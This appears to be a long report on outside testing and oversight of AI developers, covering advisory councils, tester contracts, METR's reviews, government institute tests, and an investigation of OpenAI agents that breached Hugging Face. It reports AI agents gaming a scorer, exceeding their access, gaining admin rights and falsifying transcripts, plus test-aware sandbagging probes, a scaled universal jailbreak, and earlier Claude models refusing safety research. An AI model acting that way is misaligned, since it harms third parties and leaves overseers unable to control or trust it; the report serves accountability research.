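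Independent tests of ChatGPT gave mixed results. A laboratory at MIT found the updated model significantly better in simulated mental health crises, according to an article on the MIT Media Lab's website. The laboratory had earlier worked with OpenAI on a study of heavy users. In December 2025, eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025) reported that psychologists from King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK had found troubling and sometimes dangerous advice in the free version. Both findings can be true, because a model that makes far fewer mistakes still makes some. Testers who look for dangerous answers can show that they occur without showing how often.

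Outside testers have since examined ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026. That October, Common Sense Media, a child-safety nonprofit, called it an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that guardrails OpenAI had promised did not work as described. Because these tests covered a product for teenagers, they cannot confirm or refute the 2025 figures, but they are a reason not to take a company's description of its safeguards as proof that they work.

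The clinicians' project led to a lasting change in OpenAI's procedures. OpenAI had promised to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests before each release, and it reported in its system card for GPT-5.1 that it had done so. But testing does not prevent declines. When OpenAI updated the free version of ChatGPT on 29 October 2026 to make it briefer and less flattering, ChatGPT's score on the company's own MentalHealthBench fell from 51.73 to 48.68, Infobae reports. The standard error on the new score is about 0.97. If the old score was equally uncertain, the drop is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real, though small. OpenAI disclosed the lower score and released the update anyway.

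### The council and the erotica plan

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025, two weeks before it published the clinicians' results. The council's eight members included researchers from Boston Children's Hospital and Stanford's Digital Mental Health Clinic (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI establishes eight-member wellness council to guide healthy AI interactions*). OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their job as advising the company, posing questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. OpenAI added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

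Several council members had already advised OpenAI informally, helping it decide which parental controls to build first and how to word a message telling parents that their teenager might be in distress. The company promised the council regular check-ins and recurring meetings. It also said it would share what came out of the work, but it did not commit to publishing the council's advice or replying to it.

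Hours after the announcement, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" in December. As quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*, he said that OpenAI had made the chatbot restrictive out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems, and that the company had now mitigated the serious problems. Altman had not warned his staff about the post, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, so he had probably not asked the new council either.

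Altman used improvements in how the model answers distressed users to justify relaxing the rules for other adults. But OpenAI's account of the clinicians' work mentions no test of erotic conversations. The clinicians had judged how the model responds once someone seems too attached to it. A good response at that point is little evidence of whether sexual conversations would make more people attached.

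Critics of the plan included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. According to Fortune (2025), Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the policy to age ratings for films.

### The January meeting

The council's objection became public in March 2026 through a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times syndicated as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. Members had already expressed strong reservations, and OpenAI had told them it was going ahead regardless. The report's account of their January meeting with company representatives relies on unnamed people familiar with it. Members were unanimous and furious at the meeting, and warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access the erotica. One member, pointing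 to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

The Decoder describes this as a unanimous vote, but the Journal's account of the meeting mentions no vote. Whether the council voted matters little in practice, because OpenAI had not given it the power to decide anything by vote. Axon's board did vote against the Taser drone trial, and Axon overruled it.

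Errors in OpenAI's age checks supported the fear about minors. The company planned to keep them out of adult mode partly with software that guesses a user's age from how they use ChatGPT. The Journal's sources said the software was at one point classifying minors as adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, it would treat about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 as adults, though not all of them would have looked for erotica. OpenAI replied that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

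The council was asking whether such a system was good enough for this use, and a comparison with the industry does not answer that question. An error rate that is tolerable for filtering violent stories may be far too high for sexual conversation. OpenAI could make the software stricter, but it would then mistake more adults for children. Adults were already complaining about this in early 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

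OpenAI had other precautions. Adult mode would produce erotic text but no erotic images, voice or video. The company said it trained its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and had a plan to monitor long-term effects, good and bad. The feature also had a serious case in its favor. Adults can lawfully read erotica, and some employees worried that banning it followed the same logic as older bans on culturally taboo subjects, including LGBT content. Altman had also suggested that adult mode would probably increase growth and revenue.

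### What delayed the feature

OpenAI postponed adult mode three times, first before the January meeting. Shrivastava reports in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again* that in December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and told teams to concentrate on the core of ChatGPT until the first quarter of 2026. Council members may have voiced doubts by then, but competition for staff time is enough to explain the first delay.

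In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again, saying other work was a higher priority for more users. The Journal's sources said that internal concerns and technical challenges had also contributed to the delay. "Internal concerns" might include the council's, but it might equally refer only to those of employees, whose documents listed compulsive use, overreliance and a drift towards more extreme material. OpenAI still planned to launch at that point, perhaps within a month or so, according to Futurism's summary of the Journal's reporting.

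By 26 March the company had put the feature on hold indefinitely. It told the Financial Times that it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. An AFP story on the newspaper's report, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), mentions opposition from staff and from investors, who saw a risk to OpenAI's reputation and little commercial gain, but it doesn't mention the council. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) also credits advisers. Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, links the pause to a turn towards business customers, which also led OpenAI to drop its video app, Sora, that week.

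The January meeting is the clearest evidence about the council's own influence. The members objected unanimously, presumably in their strongest terms, but OpenAI continued with its plan, so their advice was not enough by itself. It may have mattered later, by supporting employees who agreed or by alarming investors once the Journal had published it. The research OpenAI said it wanted also concerned emotional attachment, one of the two dangers the council had raised. But staff had raised it too, and the decision to drop Sora suggests that OpenAI might have dropped adult mode even without any safety objections. Minutes of the March decision or a published reply to the council could settle the matter, but OpenAI has released neither.

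The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, and the existing limits on erotic content remained in force, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The council appears to have published nothing of its own. By June 2026, OpenAI's page about the council listed six members instead of eight, without explanation, and the person from Stanford's clinic was no longer among them. Members may have left for reasons unrelated to adult mode.

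### Why OpenAI treated the two kinds of advice differently

The clinicians helped OpenAI improve a product it was already selling. OpenAI could train on their written answers and ratings, then report the result as a percentage. Lawsuits from families over harm to users gave the company another reason to improve, and eight state attorneys general sued in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). The council, by contrast, advised OpenAI to give up a product that the chief executive had announced and expected to make money from. Following that advice would also have meant backing down publicly.

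OpenAI had also set the clinicians' questions by choosing the areas and drafting the definitions for them to check. It could not set the scope of the council's objection, which challenged the whole plan.

OpenAI's response to advice seems to have depended more on how much the advice conflicted with the company's interests than on whether it concerned a chatbot's answers or a product launch. The study of heavy users prompted the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, a modest change to the product. Safety researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study too small and poorly designed, according to the article on the MIT Media Lab's website. The idea made no progress for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. Breaks reduce the time people spend with a product, so even minor design advice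 can conflict with what a company wants.

OpenAI could fairly argue against giving the council a veto because the launch was not a clinical question. Psychologists can estimate how many users might become dependent, but they have no special authority on how much risk adults may choose to take, or on how to weigh harm to a few against the enjoyment of many. The evidence on erotic chatbots was also thin, as OpenAI conceded when it called for long-term research. But these are much weaker reasons to launch before doing the research, particularly when one of the dangers was that children would gain access.

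The two groups may also differ less than they appear to, because the evidence about them comes from different sources. The account of the clinicians' work comes from OpenAI itself and, unlike its account of the gpt-oss review, lists no recommendation that it rejected. The council's opposition became public through people who spoke anonymously to a newspaper. If OpenAI had refused changes that some of the 170 clinicians asked for, its published account would probably look much the same.

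## Outside testing and review before a model is released

OpenAI's wellbeing council objected to adult mode after Altman had already announced it. OpenAI brings in outside testers for a new model earlier, while it can still change the model or postpone the launch. Their findings are also harder to dismiss than an opinion, because others can repeat the tests. But the contract between the company and the tester largely determines how much of those findings the public sees.

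### From invitation to system card

METR's test of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, followed the usual sequence. OpenAI described the process in its answers to a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI.

OpenAI divided the testing of o3 among several outside groups. METR measured how well the model could act on its own and how often it exploited flaws in the tests to raise its score. Apollo Research looked for scheming, which means deceiving people to pursue a hidden goal, and Pattern Labs tested the model's hacking skills. The US and British government institutes tested its cyber and biological capabilities, and the British institute also tested an early version of the safeguards.

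Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement before they get access. OpenAI gave its o3 testers early checkpoints, which are versions saved during development, and later the final launch candidate. Results from an early checkpoint arrive in time for the company to act on them but may not describe the released model. Testing the final candidate avoids that problem, though the results may come too late to change much. The longest continuous access any o3 tester had was between two and three weeks. Testers could send more queries than ordinary customers, up to a cap, and OpenAI let some of them use a version that doesn't refuse requests.

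For GPT-5, several testers could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Apollo's later test of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI describes in its guidance for evaluators, shows why this access matters. Apollo tested whether the model would sandbag, or deliberately do badly, in a scenario where high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly, but in 52% of the samples from this scenario, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it had recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control samples. Its good behaviour may therefore be weaker evidence of how it acts when it detects no test.

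OpenAI has the final say over what goes into the system card, the report it publishes with a model about its tests, risks and safeguards. It either agrees on excerpts with the tester or writes its own summary and shows it to the tester before release. The tester may also publish a separate report after OpenAI reviews it. METR did this for GPT-5 and says the review did not change its conclusions.

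In a "note on independence" at the start of its report on a later coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report. Because METR judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement, the team had little reason to object, and readers cannot tell whether the team would have approved a harsher verdict without changes.

### What the contract allows and prevents

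The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 allow testers to use their results for non-commercial research, teaching and academic publication. A security firm could write a paper about its tests, for example, but could not sell the findings to insurers or to businesses thinking of buying the model. Testers therefore lose one possible source of income that doesn't come from the developer.

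The tester must also get OpenAI's written approval before releasing any publication. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit it to those grounds. The excerpts do not set a deadline for OpenAI's answer or give the tester a way to appeal. OpenAI could refuse a report because it was embarrassing, or delay its answer until people had lost interest, without breaching the published terms.

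The definition of confidential information covers any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, everything that model produces, and everything the tester discovers by using it. Suppose a tester finds in March that an early checkpoint gives useful help with a dangerous experiment, and OpenAI retrains the model before launching it in May. The finding stays confidential after the launch because the March version was never released. It would also stay confidential if OpenAI cancelled the launch because of it. The terms of the agreement are confidential too, so a tester could not have published these clauses without permission.

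The confidentiality duty does not cover information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that the tester lawfully got from someone else. One excerpt, apparently from a differently drafted agreement, also ends the duty two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. It allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, as long as the tester tries to limit them, so a court might obtain a report that the public could not.

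OpenAI has less control over what evaluators publish once the model is public. It told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may test the released version and publish their results without asking permission, so it cannot suppress a fault that anyone can reproduce in that version. It can still withhold results that depended on special access, such as tests of a version without safeguards. Those results are often the best evidence of what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

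Payment is in money, credits towards the cost of running OpenAI's models, or both. Credits are worth a lot to a small nonprofit, because a model working on hours-long tasks is expensive to run.

### What the gpt-oss reviewers changed

OpenAI limited the gpt-oss review to recommendations for better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, or for additional tests. Recommendations also had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days. An earlier version of the guidelines had included safeguards. The review did not cover whether OpenAI should release the model at all.

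The reviewers were METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They read an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, an older model that OpenAI had put through the same dangerous retraining. They also had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) counts 22 recommendations, 11 of which the company acted on. METR (2025) counts slightly differently in its own account of the review.

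| Recommendations | Made | Acted on |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewers, by OpenAI's count | 22 | 11 |
| Those marked high-urgency, by OpenAI's count | 12 | 9 |
| METR's, by OpenAI's count | 17 | 9 |
| METR's, by METR's count | 17 | 8 |
| METR's high-urgency ones, by METR's count | 6 | 5, and one in part |

These figures are not quite consistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made only five, too few to account for the six other high-urgency items in OpenAI's total. OpenAI may have split or regrouped some items.

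The review did improve the testing, most importantly on ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so that one test could determine whether a model counted as "High" risk, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. It also added training data on finding such mistakes, so that a low score would not merely reflect a lack of practice. Finally, it built a new test from 52 unpublished procedures, whose answers a model could not have memorised.

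OpenAI gave public reasons for declining three high-urgency recommendations:

- A reviewer wanted every test to use best-of-N scaffolding, in which software lets the model try several times and keeps the best attempt. OpenAI had done some of this elsewhere and expected little gain from repeating everything.
- Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test measured the same thing.
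- The last was to measure how far an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions used in testing, so the comparison would reveal little.

Keeping ProtocolQA was the cautious choice. The reason for limiting the scaffolding is weaker, because OpenAI was predicting the result of a test it had decided not to run. OpenAI told METR why it had declined the other eight recommendations, but the model card does not describe those recommendations. By METR's breakdown, OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations for drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of the six for additional tests. Improving a test usually takes less work than building one, and the 14-day limit made new tests even harder to build.

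The main dispute was over what counts as "High". METR had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI listed this as done, saying it had clarified the criteria. METR called it only partly addressed, because OpenAI had published no such criteria and described its decision as holistic. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but did not share them. Outsiders can check OpenAI's scores, but without the thresholds they can't check whether those scores justify its conclusion that gpt-oss fell short of "High".

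METR published its account eleven weeks after the model's release, and OpenAI had to approve it first. METR says its conclusions did not change, but it made one material edit. Its discussion of the thresholds had mentioned differences between the published paper and the earlier draft. OpenAI treats drafts as confidential, so it asked METR to remove the reference but let METR disclose the removal. The removed passage concerned the one urgent request that METR considered only partly addressed.

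SecureBio also ran its own tests and found that the dangerously retrained gpt-oss generally did better on biological tasks than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open model available for comparison, though worse than o3. This could have been a reason to delay, since nobody can recall an open model after its release. OpenAI then compared gpt-oss with two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what was already available. That may be right, but the company itself made the last comparison on this question before release.

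### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has asked METR to review the company's whole argument that a model is safe enough, which is broader than a set of tests. The first such argument, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concerned sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as hiding flaws in safety research or corrupting its successors' training data. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

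According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers saw the unredacted risk report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, samples of test data and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. They interviewed key employees. They also asked about a deceptive persona that Anthropic had seen in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic completed a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on, but METR could not publish the answers.

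METR agreed that the risk was low. It mainly disputed the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning while doing complex tasks. METR thought that a model might act on a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing anything suspicious in its chain of thought, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. METR considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

Anthropic revised the report in response to METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version lists 3 and 9. Anthropic settled some of the issues by answering questions rather than changing the text. After METR recommended summarising the redacted evidence on how much more computing had gone into training Opus 4 than earlier models, Anthropic added to the report that METR had seen an estimate, but did not give the figure. Anthropic acknowledged that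 METR's questions had brought some points to light and helped speed up changes in its practices.

For the next review, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR examined a February 2026 version of Anthropic's report and a revised draft from March, which it expected the public version to resemble (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts the overall conclusion but raises two major objections. First, Anthropic relied heavily on artificial test scenarios without analysing in depth whether the model recognised them as tests, and METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide bad goals from such an assessment. Second, the main evidence that the model could not carry out long, complex plans was a small survey of Anthropic's staff, and METR doubted that a survey would reliably catch a new ability as it emerged.

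Access helped METR find problems that readers of the public report could not have seen. The SHADE-Arena test measures how well a model can complete a suspicious side task unnoticed during ordinary work. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better at this than earlier models, but then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological flaws and that the true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

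METR (2026) was harsher about a claim in a separate Anthropic risk report that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence "inadequate to establish this". It based its own confidence partly on its tests of the model and on the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. METR again doubted a staff survey. It also objected that the argument left out the case of a model that speeds up AI research substantially without automating all of it.

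None of these reviews could have stopped a launch, because the models were already on sale. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusions about sabotage if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it isn't available before a model is released. A company that wanted the same assurance beforehand would need stronger tests or a long period of limited use that reviewers could observe.

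Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to elect company directors, may request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but such a review is not automatic. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) says the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report and argues that it should at least do so next time.

### Tests by government institutes

The US and British institutes also test models by agreement with the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, that let it examine their models directly. Government testers have staff and classified knowledge that a nonprofit may lack, but under a voluntary agreement they depend on the developer for early access.

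When the British institute tested GPT-5.5 in 2026, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past safeguards that works on many requests. The method drew forbidden cyber content from the model for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. The testers then used Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, to write software that applied the method automatically throughout long tasks. A test of individual prompts typed by hand could easily have missed how well the attack worked at scale. OpenAI draws lessons about test design from the finding but does not say whether it blocked the method before release.

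The institute has also shown that results can depend heavily on the testers' budget. In its simulated computer networks, models performed up to 59% better when they could process 100 million tokens, or fragments of words, instead of 10 million, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A test that stops early for lack of money can therefore make a model look safer than it is, and a criminal group or foreign state might well spend more than the tester did.

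Some findings are about models being unhelpful. The British institute found that earlier Claude models often refused to take part in AI safety research. Anthropic reported a significant improvement in Opus 4.6. METR at first objected that Anthropic had not explained the change, then withdrew the objection after hearing the cause privately. The explanation has not been made public.

CAISI's results are harder for outsiders to follow. The public learns about the fixes that Brundage and colleagues credit to both institutes' tests mostly from the developers' own summaries. A summary may omit a fault's severity for good security reasons, but readers then cannot tell whether the fix was trivial or important.

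### Tests that reach real systems

Outside testing can also cause harm. In 2026, models from several developers reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some of them run with an outside firm.

The conditions that make a test informative can also make it dangerous. To find out whether a model can break into a network, testers may switch off its safeguards, give it hacking tools and let it work uninterrupted for hours. This does no outside harm if the test network is properly sealed, but if someone leaves a connection to the internet open, the model may attack a real company's server as if it were part of the test. Involving an outside firm adds more systems to configure, and each side may assume that the other has checked that the network is sealed.

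The usual security rules for testing make it harder to steal a model or spy on a tester's work, but they do not stop an authorised model from attacking the wrong target. Anthropic says that it protects its models with two-party controls, checks on each user and multifactor authentication. Outside testers connect to the models remotely, and in eligible tests the settings prevent Anthropic from storing the content. This storage setting may slow an investigation, because the tester could then hold the only complete record of what the model did.

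OpenAI's published contract excerpts also protect information, but they do not specify who must isolate the test environment, who must warn an organisation that a model has reached by mistake, or who pays for the damage. Clauses that OpenAI did not publish may cover this. If they don't, the affected organisation, which never agreed to take part, would have to rely on general law.

### How much companies disclose

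The fullest count of what companies have disclosed about outside testing comes from Wang and colleagues, who scored 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point for a question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Press reports, leaks and outsiders' analyses did not count.

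Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 75.6% of them. Corrected for chance, their agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.51, assuming both awarded points about as often as the final scores do. The whole team settled the disagreements by discussion. Much of the difficulty in scoring came from the wording of the commitments, which include phrases as broad as "protecting children".

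Eight of the 16 companies earned the point for external red teaming: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI and Stability AI. Amazon and Microsoft did not, although both earned the point for internal red teaming. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red teaming covered every kind of risk listed in the commitment.

Companies scored an average of 34.4% on third-party reporting, and eight scored zero. Despite its name, this commitment concerns rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, and whether a company's existing reward scheme for software bugs covers its AI systems, rather than reports by evaluators such as METR. The low average is surprising because such a scheme works only if people know about it, so a company that has one has little reason to hide it.

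The study's average score for protecting model weights is 17% in its summary but about 23% in its results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which scores zero on this commitment in the text and 100% in the score table. This discrepancy does not affect the scores for red teaming or third-party reporting.

The Future of Life Institute asked more detailed questions in its survey, and three companies answered. OpenAI named its five testers of o3. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI said it had commissioned outside tests but preferred not to name the testers, and said it intended to share its model with them. xAI said it had commissioned none for the model in question. Zhipu claimed more generous terms than OpenAI, including more than three weeks of access and no limit on queries, but readers cannot check this with the testers because Zhipu did not name them.

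Neither source measures the quality of the testing. Under Wang and colleagues' scoring, a day of casual probing and a month of expert work could earn the same point if the company documented both. A better count would record, for each system card, who tested the model, which version they had and for how long, and whether they could publish without approval.

### The argument over confidentiality

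Developers have good reasons to keep some results private. Attackers could use a detailed account of a jailbreak to carry it out, a biological test may contain the knowledge it is meant to guard, and training methods are valuable to competitors. METR has accepted such arguments, finding that all five redactions in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report covered material whose disclosure would harm Anthropic without adding much to public understanding of the risk. Confidentiality also makes deeper access possible. Anthropic would be very unlikely to have answered more than two dozen questions about its methods if METR could have published every reply.

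Evaluators mostly object to the company's power to decide what counts as confidential. OpenAI's published contract excerpts set no limit on its reasons for withholding approval, and METR has asked it to open its risk thresholds to outside scrutiny. Secrecy also weakens the evaluators' own conclusions, because METR dropped or downgraded some of its objections to Anthropic's reports because of information that readers cannot examine. Wang and colleagues cite work by Longpre and colleagues, who found that company policies discourage outside researchers without a contract from reporting faults, since those who probe a model without permission may fear legal action.

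Anthropic's handling of its sabotage reports is a workable compromise. The company marks each place where it has removed text and gives a reason, and METR reads the original and says publicly whether it agrees. METR thought that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside, and that the reason given for removing another should have included operational security as well as public safety. But it did not check whether the report should have included other information that METR had learned in private correspondence.

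In early 2026 METR ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Unlike in earlier arrangements, the companies had no right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could also tell readers that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the companies had withheld further information important to its conclusions. METR does not present the pilot as a robust form of accountability, and the companies took part by choice. But their participation suggests that developers may grant serious access even when they can't veto the result.

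The difference between a right to redact a report and a right to refuse its approval matters most when a finding is bad for the company. If the developer can only redact, the report is still published, with visible gaps and perhaps a complaint from the reviewer. If the developer can refuse approval, the report may never be published, and the same agreement may prevent the tester from saying that it exists.

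## Assessors inside the company after the Hugging Face attack

During a test of hacking skills in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (models that work through long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers. OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories, according to the *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from the campaign group Not For Private Gain. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were responsible, and it has called the attack a potential "warning shot" about losing control of AI.

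Pre-release testing might never have covered this danger, because the main model involved was internal. Outsiders had to see OpenAI's records and talk to its staff to understand the attack. Within two months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as employees.

### Six days at OpenAI

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR publicly called on AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted to know what "motives" had driven the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. METR wanted the investigations done preferably by independent researchers.

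OpenAI reached an agreement with METR on 29 July, and the investigators started work on OpenAI's premises that evening. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a plan for two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

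OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate. The investigators also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for any further data. They could not question the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack.

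For the first two visits, the assessors had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. That sample showed what the attackers did, but gave little evidence of how the attack grew out of everything else the agents were doing. METR pointed out the gap in a draft, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check this set, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. METR had no right to these records, but OpenAI would have looked bad if METR had reported publicly that the evidence was too patchy to support firm conclusions.

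The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI set the date range and added one of the questions, on whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators were not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes or the agents' later intrusion into its systems. They also could not cover how the behaviour arose in training, which METR had called a central question days earlier.

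### What the investigators found

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many of the agents had received unsolvable tasks by accident, and they began looking for a way to cheat.

When OpenAI first reported the attack, The Decoder described the agents as having broken in to steal the solutions to the test. METR later found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A company that accepted the first explanation might only lock away the solutions, which would not have stopped these agents because they had already worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face partly to get around a check they believed the scorer would make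 on how they had obtained those answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check.

Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to collect information for the group, and together the agents reached goals that none could have reached alone. They also researched ways to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, though METR saw only small, fairly obvious trials of the technique.

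At least one agent decided not to take part and described another agent's actions as malicious, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. The data cannot show how common such refusals were, because METR studied only agents that had used the message board. The tens of thousands of other agents may have disapproved of the board or never found it.

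### AI agents reading the records of AI agents

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, search for patterns and pick out a few passages for a human to inspect. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages.

The agents' work was often poor. One missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote on X that the agents' output often left out key details, was wrong or overconfident, or was very hard to understand. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but admit they often had to defer to the agents and that other mistakes probably remain.

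A worse problem was that the analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it. METR was also not confident that it would have noticed.

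Using another developer's model would have avoided some of this, though OpenAI might have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor. The investigators say they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI. The alternative to a quick investigation with errors was a much longer one, which would have required OpenAI to give them access for months.

The records may also be incomplete. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

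These weaknesses have less effect on the number of messages and the rough number of participants, which come from records that METR could count and cross-check. The accounts of what particular agents were thinking, and of how impressive their teamwork was, depend much more on the analysis agents' judgement.

### Who controlled the report

Before the work began, OpenAI agreed that METR could broadly describe the scope and terms of the engagement. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

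OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in places as a result. METR says it knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of its judgement calls. It stands by its substantive conclusions.

One LessWrong reader objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation after imposing such restrictive terms. The reader wanted access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require companies to submit to investigation after serious enough incidents. The comparison is fair on scope, because a crash investigator would not normally agree to leave out the airline's safeguards, its repairs and what happened the following week. But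 no such agency existed for AI in July, and METR was inside OpenAI eight days after the disclosure.

### The promises of September

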